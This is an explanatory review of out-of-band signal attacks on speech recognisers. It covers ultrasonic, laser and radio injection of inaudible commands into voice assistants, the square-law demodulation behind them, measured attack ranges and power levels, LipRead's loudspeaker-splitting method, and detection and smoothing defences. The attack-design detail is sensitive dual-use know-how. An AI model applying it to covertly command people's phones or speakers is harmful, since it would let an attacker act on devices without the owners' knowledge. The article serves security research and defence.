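# Out-of-band signal attacks on speech recognition, and smoothing as a defence

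## How a microphone feeds a speech recogniser, and where a false signal can enter

A speech recogniser is software that turns digitised sound into text. Phones, smart speakers and cars use one to take spoken commands. Speech reaches the recogniser through the front end, a short chain of electronics made up of a microphone, an amplifier, an analogue filter and an analogue-to-digital converter. Since the early 2010s, security researchers have used ultrasound, radio waves and laser light to make this hardware produce a recording of a command that nobody in the room heard. These are called out-of-band signals because they lie outside the frequency range, or the physical channel, that the microphone's designers meant it to sense.

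Speech recognisers are also sensitive to tiny changes in ordinary audio, a separate weakness for which researchers have developed defences loosely called smoothing. These defences blur the recording, randomise it or remove parts of it before it reaches the recogniser, in the hope of disrupting a malicious signal while preserving normal speech. Whether smoothing also helps against an out-of-band signal depends on where the false signal enters the chain from air to text and where the smoothing acts.

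### From air to text

Sound is a variation in air pressure, and its frequency, measured in hertz, is the number of times the pressure rises and falls each second. By convention, the upper limit of human hearing is about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), and anything higher is ultrasound. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of ultrasonic commands, used frequencies above 20 kHz because children can still hear tones between 18 and 20 kHz.

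Most phones and wearable devices contain a MEMS microphone, a miniature mechanical sensor in a chip-sized package. It has a thin membrane facing a fixed plate with holes. Sound passes through the holes and bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance between membrane and plate. Because the charge on them stays nearly constant, the voltage between them also changes, following the air pressure. An amplifier then enlarges this voltage, and an analogue low-pass filter weakens frequencies above the audible range.

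The converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second, and stores each measurement as a number. These numbers can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, the Nyquist limit, which here is 22.05 kHz. A wave measured fewer than twice per cycle gives the same numbers as some slower wave, an effect called aliasing. For example, a 30 kHz tone sampled at 44.1 kHz gives the same numbers as a 14.1 kHz tone. In general, a frequency *f* appears at |*f* − *k*·*f*ₛ|, where *f*ₛ is the sampling rate and *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*ₛ. Preventing aliasing is one reason to put a low-pass filter before the converter.

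*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) divides the software in a typical recogniser of that time into four steps. Pre-processing removes frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and sections that are too quiet. Feature extraction cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds, or some 880 samples at the rate above, and computes a compact description of the dominant frequencies in each. A trained model matches these features to text, and a final step ranks the candidate texts using grammar and information about which words tend to occur together. The phones and speakers that Zhang and colleagues studied first waited for a wake phrase, which some products accepted only in the owner's voice. A cloud service then usually transcribed the command, and the device carried it out, for example by dialling a number or opening a web page.

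The row of numbers does not show what changed the voltage. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, regard this as the root problem. Cryptography can secure the digital link between a sensor and a processor, but it cannot authenticate the measurement or the analogue wiring that carries it.

### Why ultrasound seemed harmless

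In theory, three parts of the recording chain should keep ultrasound out. The microphone is rated for sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, the low-pass filter removes any higher frequencies it picks up, and the converter cannot represent frequencies above the Nyquist limit. People also argued that even if some ultrasound was recorded, the recogniser would not understand it because it would not resemble a human voice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who considered it impossible for a device to receive voices above 20 kHz.

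In a linear sensor, the output voltage is a fixed multiple of the physical signal. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, write this as *v*(*t*) = α·*s*(*t*), where α is the sensitivity. A linear part can make a frequency stronger or weaker but cannot create a new one, so if every part is linear, a filter that removes everything above 20 kHz removes an ultrasonic signal entirely.

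Real parts are only approximately linear. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor weaknesses, describe the output as *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + …, where *x* is the input. The squared term matters most here because, when two tones go in, it adds tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. Two ultrasonic tones 2 kHz apart therefore produce a 2 kHz tone in the voltage, well within the range of speech, although the air never carried one. An attacker can exploit this nonlinearity by varying the strength of an ultrasonic carrier wave in step with a spoken command. The hardware then recovers the command by itself, an unintended effect that the attack literature calls demodulation.

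The low-pass filter does not stop the attack because it comes after the microphone and amplifier, where demodulation happens. The signal that reaches the filter contains an ultrasonic carrier and a command at speech frequency, and the filter removes the carrier and passes the command.

Filters and converters can also let a false signal through. The simplest low-pass filter, one resistor and one capacitor, passes a fraction 1/√(1 + (ω*RC*)²) of a wave's amplitude, where ω is 2π times the frequency, *R* the resistance and *C* the capacitance. That fraction shrinks as the frequency rises but never reaches zero; at ten times the filter's cutoff frequency, it is about a tenth. Converters contain a stage of this kind, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that its cutoff is often far above the sampling rate, so it offers little protection without a separate filter in front. They also report a 2019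 experiment in which Giechaskiel and colleagues tested six converters from four manufacturers. All six demodulated a signal on a high-frequency carrier, generally even when the carrier's frequency was several times the converter's sampling rate.

Ordinary product testing is unlikely to reveal these flaws. According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers test accuracy and linearity with in-band signals, and their datasheets omit the response to out-of-band signals. Xiao and colleagues also think it is impractical to eliminate all such flaws through design, because they are inherent in the materials and circuits.

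### What counts as an out-of-band attack

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen surveyed the field and found the same sort of attack under half a dozen names, including injection, spoofing and intentional interference. They chose the term "out-of-band signal injection attacks" and defined these as "adversarial manipulations of interfaces not intended for communication" that create a difference between a true physical property and its digitised version. The interfaces belong to sensors, such as microphones, or to actuators, such as motors.

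The definition excludes several kinds of attack. Reading secrets from a device's stray emissions does not count, because it changes no measurement. Forging messages on a wireless link does not count, because cryptography can protect the link. Nor does jamming a satellite-navigation receiver, because the receiver is built to take in radio signals and the jammer simply sends stronger ones. The attacker must also leave the measured quantity alone, which rules out holding a flame to a temperature sensor or playing audible sound to a microphone. This last rule matters most for speech recognition, because it excludes every attack that plays doctored sound in the audible range through a loudspeaker.

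Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace the attacks to five sources of vulnerability, and for each published attack they mark which ones its authors held responsible. Eight of the attacks in their list worked on microphones. Five used ultrasound, and three used radio waves or a power line. Counting the marks gives this picture:

| Source of vulnerability | What it means | Ultrasound (of 5) | Radio or power line (of 3) |
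|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | A part responds strongly at a certain frequency, as when a wire acts as an unintended antenna | 0 | 3 |
| Nonlinearity | A part creates frequencies absent from its input | 5 | 2 |
| Improper filtering | Too much unwanted signal passes on to the amplifier or converter | 0 | 2 |
| Poor shielding | Nothing keeps the signal away from the vulnerable part | 0 | 2 |
| Insecure algorithms | Sampling or processing software makes the false reading easier to exploit | 3 | 2 |

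The counts are rough because they are based on each paper's claims, not on a common test. For example, one radio attack is not marked for nonlinearity, although according to the survey's text, nonlinearities demodulated its signal. The ultrasound column is still informative, because every attack in it depended on nonlinearity. A better filter placed after the amplifier would act too late to stop those attacks.

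A later survey by Xiao and colleagues classifies weaknesses by the physics of the signal. They call a weakness *out-of-range* if the signal is of the right physical type but too strong or at the wrong frequency, as with ultrasound at a microphone, and *cross-field* if it is of another type, such as light. Their survey also covers stray emissions, which Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude. They object, with some justification, that earlier authors used "out-of-band" inconsistently, some referring to a frequency band and others to a covert communication channel. Both surveys exclude in-band audio that only tricks the recogniser's model.

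### Three ways for a command to go unheard

A command's frequency may be too high for people to hear. The command is still sound and still moves the microphone's membrane, but if the microphone were perfectly linear, an ideal low-pass filter after it would remove the signal.

A false signal can also enter as light or radio waves instead of sound, so these attacks do not depend on how well people in the room hear. *Light Commands* (2020) presents a laser attack. According to Xiao and colleagues, the light heats the microphone, and the heat produces movement, which produces a voltage. Radio waves can bypass the membrane. The wires leading to the amplifier pick them up like an antenna, and the amplifier demodulates them.

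Finally, a false signal can enter as an in-band perturbation, a small change within the normal audio range, computed to make the recogniser output a wrong text chosen by the attacker. The attacker starts from a harmless recording and searches for an altered version that produces this text while staying close to the original. For example, a listener might hear a greeting while the recogniser transcribes an order to open the door. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to keep the change imperceptible. Many attackers cap its size, requiring ‖*x* − *x*\*‖ < ε for the original *x*, the altered version *x*\* and some small ε. Others limit its strength relative to the original sound, or place it close to frequencies already present in the recording, where the ear tends to miss it.

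In this last case the front end records the sound faithfully, and the error arises later, in the model. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, cite an attack that changed a waveform by less than 0.1 per cent and made DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser of the time, transcribe any text the attackers wanted. But that attack worked on files, and its inventors reported no threat from sound played through the air. Five years later, Wang and colleagues tried a range of attacks on Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found these products more resistant than the literature had suggested, especially to sound played over the air. An ultrasonic command avoids this difficulty because it does not rely on a tiny change to the waveform reaching the microphone intact.

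Researchers as well as outsiders call all three "inaudible". *Metamorph*, listed in the bibliography of *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), has "Injecting Inaudible Commands" in its title, but Wang and colleagues class the attack as an in-band perturbation. Gong and Poellabauer are more careful in their list of attack types, where they call the ultrasound and radio attacks "inaudible" and the in-band ones "human-imperceptible". Both terms describe what a listener perceives, and are worth keeping distinct from "out-of-band", which describes a signal outside the range a sensor is meant to detect. A tone that disrupts a drone's gyroscope is out-of-band even if people can hear it, because a gyroscope is not meant to sense sound.

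Some attacks that people group with these fit none of the three. Carlini and colleagues garbled spoken commands so that phones still recognised them but people mostly did not. Phones recognised 60 per cent of the garbled commands, against 85 per cent of clear ones. Listeners understood a garbled wake phrase in 22 per cent of trials, but a garbled emergency call in 94 per cent. These commands are audible, which Song and Mittal (2017) gave as their reason for using ultrasound in *Inaudible Voice Commands*. Gong and Poellabauer point out that malware with sufficient permissions can also pass an audio file straight to the software without playing it. This is silent, but it bypasses the microphone and is a problem for the operating system.

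### What smoothing was meant to stop

Three kinds of smoothing appear often in speech research. Waveform filters replace each audio sample with a mean, median or other filtered value of its neighbours. Randomized smoothing runs the recogniser on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs, which can give a provable guarantee. The third kind removes the parts of a recording that a human listener would not notice, so the recogniser works from roughly what a person hears.

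The designers of smoothing defences mainly had in-band perturbations in mind, and smoothing makes sense against those. Such perturbations are small and finely tuned, so a modest change to the signal may ruin them and leave the speech intelligible. Wang and colleagues make this argument for down-sampling, a related method that lowers the recording's sampling rate.

Once the converter has digitised an ultrasonic or laser-borne command, the recording contains it as speech at speech frequencies, often louder than anything else. Someone who played the file back would hear the command. A filter mild enough to preserve the owner's voice will tend to preserve the command too, and a method that removes what people cannot hear would not obviously remove it.

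## Commands carried on ultrasound: the DolphinAttack experiments

In 2017, three research groups showed that ordinary microphones record certain ultrasonic signals at audible frequencies. *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) used the effect to send data and jam recordings. Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China used it to send spoken commands in their DolphinAttack experiments, and Song and Mittal independently did much the same at Princeton. All three groups relied on the squared term in a microphone's response. School trigonometry shows how that term rebuilds a command from sound that contains no speech frequencies.

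### How squaring recovers a command

Zhang and colleagues treat the microphone as a part whose output is A·s + B·s². Here s is the incoming sound, A is the ordinary gain and B is the gain of the squared term. The attacker varies the strength of a carrier at an ultrasonic frequency f_c in step with the command. If the command is a single tone at a speech frequency f_m, the sound is

s(t) = (1 + m·cos(2πf_m t))·cos(2πf_c t)

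The number m, called the modulation depth, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the strength swings. Squaring the sound gives

s² = (1 + 2m·cos(2πf_m t) + m²·cos²(2πf_m t))·cos²(2πf_c t)

Because cos²x = ½ + ½·cos 2x, the last factor is ½ plus a wave at twice the carrier frequency. Everything multiplied by that wave stays ultrasonic. The same identity turns the part multiplied by ½ into

½ + m²/4 + m·cos(2πf_m t) + (m²/4)·cos(2π·2f_m t)

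The two constants make no sound. The term with amplitude m is the command at its original frequency, and the last term is a by-product at twice that frequency. The linear part of the output, A·s, contains only ultrasound, at f_c and f_c ± f_m. The low-pass filter removes everything ultrasonic, so the converter receives the command, with amplitude B·m, and the by-product.

A 1 kHz tone modulated onto a 30 kHz carrier, for example, travels through the air as tones at 29, 30 and 31 kHz, all inaudible. Squaring adds a constant and tones at 1, 2, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 kHz, and a filter with a cutoff near 20 kHz then leaves only the tones at 1 and 2 kHz. The 1 kHz tone comes from the gap between the carrier and each of its neighbours, and the 2 kHz tone from the gap between the two neighbours.

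The by-product has m/4 of the wanted tone's amplitude (m²/4 divided by m), which is a quarter at full modulation and an eighth when m is one half. Lowering m therefore makes the attacker's command cleaner but weaker. With real speech v(t) in place of the tone, the filter passes B·(m·v + m²v²/2). The first term is a faithful copy of the speech, and the second is a distorted copy in which the speech's frequencies have mixed with each other.

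The attack needs loud ultrasound because the strength of the recovered command is proportional to the square of the sound pressure at the microphone. Doubling the pressure therefore quadruples the command. In open air, pressure roughly halves each time the distance doubles, which reduces the recovered command to about a quarter but ordinary speech only to about half.

The method depends on the steady carrier, the 1 in the formula for s(t). Roy and colleagues worked out that without it, the square contains a tone at 2f_m but none at f_m. Software that decodes data can allow for this, but a speech recogniser would receive v² instead of v.

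Real microphones follow the square-law model only loosely. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a tablet on an ultrasonic carrier, the tablet also recorded tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. On carriers not far above 20 kHz, these extra tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, which made commands hard to recognise. A pure square law would make the 800 Hz tone at most a quarter as strong as the 400 Hz tone and produce nothing at 1,200 Hz. Higher powers of the input, or other circuits in the tablet, must have contributed.

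### Evidence from inside the microphone

The derivation assumes that the membrane moves at ultrasonic frequencies and that B is large enough to matter. Roy and colleagues checked both assumptions by measuring the voltage in a microphone's circuit before its low-pass filter. A 60 kHz tone showed up clearly, so the membrane was responding to it. When they played two ultrasonic tones together, a tone at the difference of the two frequencies stood well above the noise. The products of the cubed term barely rose above it, which supports a model that stops at the squared term.

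They then played tones at 45 and 50 kHz to unmodified devices, including phones, a smartwatch, a camera, a laptop and hearing aids. All of them recorded a clear 5 kHz tone, so the weakness was evidently not confined to one maker's microphone.

Zhang and colleagues investigated where in the front end the new frequency arises. Engineers already knew that amplifiers demodulate high-frequency signals, but not whether microphones do. So the team measured the microphone's output voltage before it reached the amplifier, and found the test tone there with both a MEMS microphone and an electret microphone, an older type, taken from a headphone. If the microphone itself demodulates the signal, even a filter placed directly after it cannot remove the whole command.

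*BackDoor* used ultrasound mainly to send data and to jam hidden microphones, not to attack speech recognisers. Its data link carried 4,000 bits a second over one metre. The jammer broadcast ultrasonic noise that microphones recorded as audible noise. Within 3.5 metres, people and recognition software could make out less than 15 per cent of the recorded words. Roy and colleagues warned that criminals could use the same method to stop phones from making emergency calls.

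They also found that the voice attacks can be audible. Loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so a loudspeaker playing an amplitude-modulated carrier demodulates some of the signal itself and sends it into the room as sound. Seven listeners rated the loudness of various signals from 0 to 10. At the strongest setting, they gave amplitude-modulated ultrasound an average of 0.68, against 3.06 for a comparable audible signal. The listeners heard nothing when the team used other kinds of signal, split between two loudspeakers so that the parts met only in the microphone.

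Both voice attacks used amplitude modulation, the method that Roy and colleagues had rejected. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their commands are "completely inaudible" is therefore safest to read as describing the frequencies they meant to transmit. In one of their tests, which used a phone as the transmitter, some of the signal leaked below 20 kHz and sounded like crickets.

### Does the result still resemble speech?

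A word is harder to send on ultrasound than a tone because it mixes many frequencies that change from moment to moment. To test whether a word survives, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of "Hey": the original from a speech synthesiser, a phone's recording of the original played aloud, and a phone's recording of the original sent on ultrasound.

They described each version by its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, the features that many recognisers of the time computed for each frame of sound. Software measures the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear perceives pitch, takes the logarithm of each measurement, and condenses the results into a short list of numbers. The list captures the broad shape of the spectrum, which distinguishes one speech sound from another, and leaves out most of the fine detail.

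The distance between two such descriptions is the mel-cepstral distortion. In its usual form, the distortion in one frame is

(10/ln 10)·√(2·Σ(c_d − c′_d)²)

where c_d and c′_d are the coefficients numbered d in the two versions, and the final score is the average over all frames. Identical sounds score 0. Against the original, the recording of audible playback scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6. According to Zhang and colleagues, recognisers typically accept voices that score below 8, a limit they took from lecture notes on speech synthesis.

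The ultrasonic "Hey" barely passed, and one word on one phone is weak evidence. The team took the score as encouragement to continue, and the transcriptions from commercial recognisers provide stronger evidence.

### Sixteen devices on a bench

Zhang and colleagues tested seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, on 16 device models. Most were phones, tablets and computers, but there was also a watch, a smart speaker and a car. In one test, they woke the assistant by hand and then sent an ultrasonic command, for example to call a number or open a web page. In another, they sent the wake phrase by ultrasound. They counted a success only if the transcript matched the command exactly. This was strict, since a device might well switch to airplane mode after recognising only the word "airplane".

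Other choices favoured the attack. Apart from the car, the devices stood in a laboratory with moderate background noise, their microphones facing the loudspeaker. If a device had several microphones, the team tested the one that demodulated best.

These are the greatest distances at which the attacks worked on ten of the models:

| Device | Recogniser | Command, after waking by hand | Wake phrase |
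|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | Built-in system | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
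| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

Three of the 16 device models accepted a command from more than a metre away. Half either accepted no command or accepted one only from 30 cm or less. The iPhone 6 Plus recognised none, and Zhang and colleagues later cite it as a phone that resists the attack well. This contradicts their statement that all the tested hardware interpreted the commands correctly.

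Results vary widely even among phones from one manufacturer running the same assistant, which suggests that the audio hardware matters more than the recogniser. One phone accepted commands on carriers across a band more than 20 kHz wide, while another accepted them only at a few isolated frequencies. Two phones of the same model performed similarly, with maximum distances of 30 and 21 cm. Software also made some difference. On the phone that accepted Siri commands from 30 cm, voice search in the Chrome browser worked only up to 16 cm.

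Further tests, mostly on the Apple Watch, measured the effects of language and background noise. The team sent a wake phrase and two commands in five languages, ten times each, from 20 cm away. The watch recognised the wake phrase every time and the two commands in 96 and 98 per cent of attempts, so the method does not depend on English. Noise had a larger effect. When the team played recorded background sound at the level of a busy street, the watch still recognised the wake phrase in 90 per cent of attempts, but recognised the command to turn on airplane mode in only 30 per cent. At café level, it recognised that command in 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the command's lower rate to its length, because one wrong word makes the whole command fail.

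### Waking an assistant trained on its owner's voice

At the time of the study, Alexa responded to anyone, while Siri accepted its wake phrase only in a voice like its owner's. After the wake phrase, Siri accepted commands in any voice.

Zhang and colleagues tested this protection by training Siri on a synthetic voice from Google and then trying 89 other synthetic voices from nine suppliers. Of these, 35 (39 per cent) woke the phone, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake. An attacker who tried the voices in random order would have needed two or three attempts on average. Splicing the wake phrase together from fragments of other words in the trained voice also worked.

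The experiment used a single iPhone 4s whose "owner" was a synthetic voice, so the rate for human owners could be higher or lower. Even so, voice matching made the attack harder but did not prevent it in this test. This corrects a claim in BBC's *'Dolphin' attacks fool Amazon, Google voice assistants*, a news report on the two voice studies, that the attack would not work on systems trained to respond to one person.

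### The Princeton result

Song and Mittal tested each attack 50 times in a closed meeting room. An Android phone turned on airplane mode all 50 times at 3 metres, and an Amazon Echo added milk to a shopping list 40 times at 2 metres. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

These trials give an attack success rate at a fixed distance, which a list of maximum distances does not. However, each rate covers only one command on one device, and 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

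Their work also shows that a measured maximum distance is a poor guide to a device's safety. In a demonstration, they made a Nexus 5X phone open its camera from 2 metres away, whereas Zhang and colleagues could get a command into the same model from no more than 6 cm. The commands differed, and Zhang and colleagues required a perfect transcript, but a more than thirtyfold difference suggests that the attacker's equipment and signal matter a great deal. The distances in the table were achieved with one laboratory's equipment, and a better-equipped attacker might reach further.

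Song and Mittal also measured how range depends on the power supplied to the loudspeaker. When they raised the power by a factor of 2.6, the range to the phone grew from 2.2 to 3.5 metres, a factor of 1.6, or about the square root of 2.6. This is expected if a device responds above a certain sound pressure, because pressure is proportional to the square root of the power and inversely proportional to distance. By the same rule, doubling the range takes four times the power.

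An attacker cannot keep raising the power to extend the range, because the loudspeaker's own nonlinearity eventually makes the command audible. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list this as an open problem, and a later attack that reached 7.6 metres worked around it by dividing the command's frequencies among several loudspeakers.

### How loud and how close

Zhang and colleagues measured a sound level of 125 decibels (dB) at 10 cm from their loudspeaker. Every 20 dB is a tenfold increase in pressure, so this is about 25 times the pressure of the 97 dB noise that Roy and colleagues liken to a jackhammer. People nearby do not notice the sound because its frequency is too high for them to hear.

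The level needed at the device was lower but still high. The Apple Watch recognised every command to call a number once the ultrasound exceeded 106.2 dB, and the Galaxy S6 Edge did so at about 114 dB. Sound spreading freely loses 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, so ultrasound at 125 dB at 10 cm would fall to 114 dB at about 36 cm and 106.2 dB at about 87 cm. The measured ranges were 36 cm for the Galaxy and 111 cm for the watch, so spreading explains much of the difference between their ranges.

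A portable transmitter had a shorter range. With an ordinary phone as the source, the team could control the watch from only 2 cm away, and adding a small amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer extended this to 27 cm. That might be enough to reach a device on a crowded train, but the background noise would make the attack harder. *SUAD* (2025) points out that a barrier between the loudspeaker and the device can block ultrasound travelling through air. People may also notice an inaudible attack, because the assistant may reply aloud or light up its screen.

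Nobody had openly carried out such attacks outside a laboratory when Giechaskiel and Rasmussen published their survey in 2020. A successful attack might leave little trace, so the lack of known cases does not show that the attacks are impractical. However, the published success rates all come from favourable conditions.

### What manufacturers said, and what has happened since

Google and Amazon told the BBC that they were reviewing the research. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, told the BBC that the attack was certainly possible but questioned whether it was realistic, since smart speakers are designed not to do harmful things. He expected manufacturers to make their products ignore the higher frequencies. Software alone could not do this, because the command is already at speech frequencies once it has been recorded. The Zhejiang team proposed microphones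 that suppress ultrasound, a circuit that cancels the injected command, and a classifier that detects it.

The subject returned to the news in May 2018, when Fortune (2018), summarising a report in The New York Times, described hidden commands that researchers had demonstrated in laboratories. Apparently around the same time, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported the companies' responses in more detail, in an article that also covered in-band perturbations. Amazon said it had taken steps to secure the Echo but did not disclose specific measures. Google said its Assistant had features to mitigate undetectable commands. Both companies' assistants could also refuse certain commands unless they recognised the user's voice. Apple said its HomePod speaker was designed not to do things like unlock doors, and that an iPhone had to be unlocked before Siri would act on commands involving sensitive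 data.

Apart from Google's unspecified features, these measures limit what a command can do or whose voice can give it. They act after the microphone has recorded the false speech, and none of the companies described a change to the microphone. The limits are still useful, because an attacker who can only add items to a shopping list poses little threat. How well they protect users depends on which commands a manufacturer treats as sensitive, and on whether voice matching is stricter than Zhang and colleagues found it to be in Siri.

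Recent papers still treat ultrasonic commands as a threat. *MetaGuardian* (2025) lists them among the covert attacks that voice assistants are vulnerable to, and says the amplifier's nonlinearity makes them possible. It adds that filters ahead of the amplifier can reduce the effect, but that modifying commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult. According to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025), the microphones in smart devices can often detect ultrasound.

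General statements like these are weaker evidence than a test of a particular phone on sale in 2026. The 2017 distances cannot replace such a test, because they were 4 cm for one iPhone and 175 cm for another only a few generations apart.

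## Longer range and ordinary loudspeakers: LipRead and near-ultrasound attacks

The ultrasonic attacks of 2017 needed a special loudspeaker within a few metres of the device. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), three of whom had written *BackDoor*, sent inaudible commands to an Amazon Echo from about 7.6 metres away in *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense*. Their system, LipRead, also includes a detector for this kind of attack. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, sent commands through ordinary phones, televisions and car stereos.

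### Why more power makes the attack audible

The loudspeaker limits how much power an attacker can use, because its diaphragm and amplifier demodulate part of a loud carrier and make the command audible. *Light Commands* also gives this as the reason the early attacks had a short range.

In open air, doubling the pressure of the ultrasound doubles the distance from which it can trigger a device. The leak comes from the squared term, so its pressure quadruples, and people can hear it from four times as far away. If an attack reaches 1.5 metres and a bystander can just hear the leak from 1 metre, extending the attack to 3 metres makes the leak audible from 4 metres, and extending it to 6 metres makes it audible from 16. This calculation ignores echoes and background noise. It also ignores absorption by the air, which is much stronger for ultrasound than for speech and makes long range even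 harder to achieve.

Roy, Shen and colleagues confirmed the leak by having five volunteers stand at marked places in their building and note how loud it seemed. They add that Song and Mittal's attack reached 3 metres only by becoming partly audible.

### Dividing the command among many loudspeakers

*BackDoor* had shown that two loudspeakers can each play a silent part of a signal that becomes audible only in the microphone. LipRead applies this idea to speech. One loudspeaker plays the bare carrier, and another plays the carrier multiplied by the speech *v*(*t*). The microphone squares the sum of the two signals, and the result contains the speech because squaring multiplies one signal by the other. Neither loudspeaker can make that product alone. The first leaks only a silent constant, and the second leaks *v*², a garbled version of the command.

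At high power, people can hear the garbled version too. To prevent this, the team divided the speech into frequency bands and played each band through a different group of loudspeakers. Frequencies then mix only with others in the same band, so each loudspeaker's leak is weaker and covers a narrower range. The differences between frequencies in a narrow band are small, so much of the leak falls at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor.

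Roy, Shen and colleagues describe the remaining leak as concentrated below 50 Hz, but this does not follow from their formulas. Squaring also creates frequencies at about twice those in the band. For example, a 1 kHz tone sent without its carrier travels as two ultrasonic tones 2 kHz apart, and so leaks at 2 kHz. The prototype divided speech into only six bands, so many frequencies within a band were more than 50 Hz apart.

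To judge whether anyone could hear the leak, the team compared it with the threshold-of-hearing curve, which gives the quietest sound that people can detect at each frequency. They used a computer to choose band edges that kept the leak as far below the curve as possible at its worst frequency. Dividing the signal lowered the leak from almost 5 dB above the curve to between 5 and 10 dB below it. This is indirect evidence, because the five volunteers had judged only the undivided signal and the team described no listening test of the divided one. Someone with unusually good hearing might also notice a sound below the curve.

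### How far the attacks reached

With 61 small loudspeakers and 6 watts of power, the team sent 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones, against 130 kinds of background noise. They summarise the range as 25 feet (7.62 metres), though the detailed results are slightly lower for the Echo, which accepted half of the wake phrases at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The greatest distances were 8.2 metres for an iPhone and 9.1 metres for a Samsung phone. The range for complete commands was slightly shorter, because the team required every word to be recognised correctly.

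These numbers rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. For the phones' wake phrases, the team assumed the attacker already had a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. They wanted to show that someone in a car parked on the road could control a device indoors. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, Yan and colleagues (2019), from the DolphinAttack team, increased the range from 1.7 to 19.8 metres by testing different set-ups. The published distances are not directly comparable, because LipRead's 7.3 metres is the distance at which half of the wake phrases fail, whereas Song and Mittal reported distances at which most or all commands succeeded. Later summaries can also introduce errors. Xia and colleagues list LipRead's range as up to 11.89 metres, more than any distance its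 inventors reported.

Power is harder still to compare, because the watts supplied to a loudspeaker do not measure how much ultrasound reaches the device. If range grows with the square root of power, as in Song and Mittal's measurements, LipRead's array would need about 44 watts instead of 6 to reach an Echo at 19.8 metres, not counting absorption by the air.

Even a perfectly linear loudspeaker would have a limited range, because air is itself slightly nonlinear. Some commercial products use this effect to create audible sound along a narrow beam from very strong ultrasound. Roy, Shen and colleagues noticed traces of it on rare occasions. They left open whether more power would carry a command through walls or cause new leaks, including inside the human ear.

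### The trace that squaring leaves in a recording

An ultrasound microphone would easily reveal these attacks, but existing devices do not have one, so the LipRead team looked for evidence in the ordinary recording. When a person speaks, the microphone records the speech signal *v* plus some noise. When an attacker sends the same words on ultrasound, the recording also contains the distorted copy created by squaring, which is proportional to *v*². The recogniser transcribes both recordings as the same text.

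Part of *v*² lies at frequencies lower than any human voice. Voiced speech consists of a fundamental frequency, heard as the pitch, and harmonics at multiples of it. The pitch is always above 50 Hz, but it wavers, so each harmonic occupies a band roughly 20 Hz wide. Squaring produces tones at the differences between frequencies in that band. For example, tones at 200 and 210 Hz give a tone at 10 Hz, as well as tones at 400, 410 and 420 Hz. The low frequencies also appear in the short-time average of *v*², which is never negative. This average is the power of the speech, and it rises and falls with the syllables, a few times a second.

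An alarm for any energy below 50 Hz did not work well. Fans, air conditioners and wind produce such energy too, and an attacker can make the trace smaller by sending a softer signal. LipRead therefore combines three measurements:

| Measurement | How it is made | Why an attack differs from speech |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency power | Add up the energy below 50 Hz | The squared term puts energy there and a voice does not |
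| Correlation | Compare the rise and fall of energy below about 20 Hz with that of the voice's fundamental frequency | The trace follows the speech, while ordinary rumble does not |
| Amplitude skew | Compare the largest upward and downward swings of the waveform | *v*² is never negative, so it pushes the peaks upward |

Before computing the correlation, the software discards moments when the fundamental is weak, because noise would dominate them. For the skew, it averages the largest tenth of the peaks so that a single click does not determine the result.

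Each recording then becomes a point in three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each measurement. LipRead classifies the recording as an attack or not by where that point lies relative to an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The team chose the ellipsoid that gave the fewest missed attacks and false alarms. They say the classifier needs no training, meaning that nobody has to adjust it for a new device or speaker. However, they fitted the ellipsoid to recordings and do not describe a separate test set, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

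### How accurate the detector is

The test collection contained 5 hours of human commands and 7 hours of attacks. Roy, Shen and colleagues measured precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm. For all attacks, precision was 97 per cent and recall 98 per cent. For attacks without deliberate disguise, they report 98 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall in one place, and an average of 99 per cent for both in another. Loud household noise lowered precision a little but hardly affected recall.

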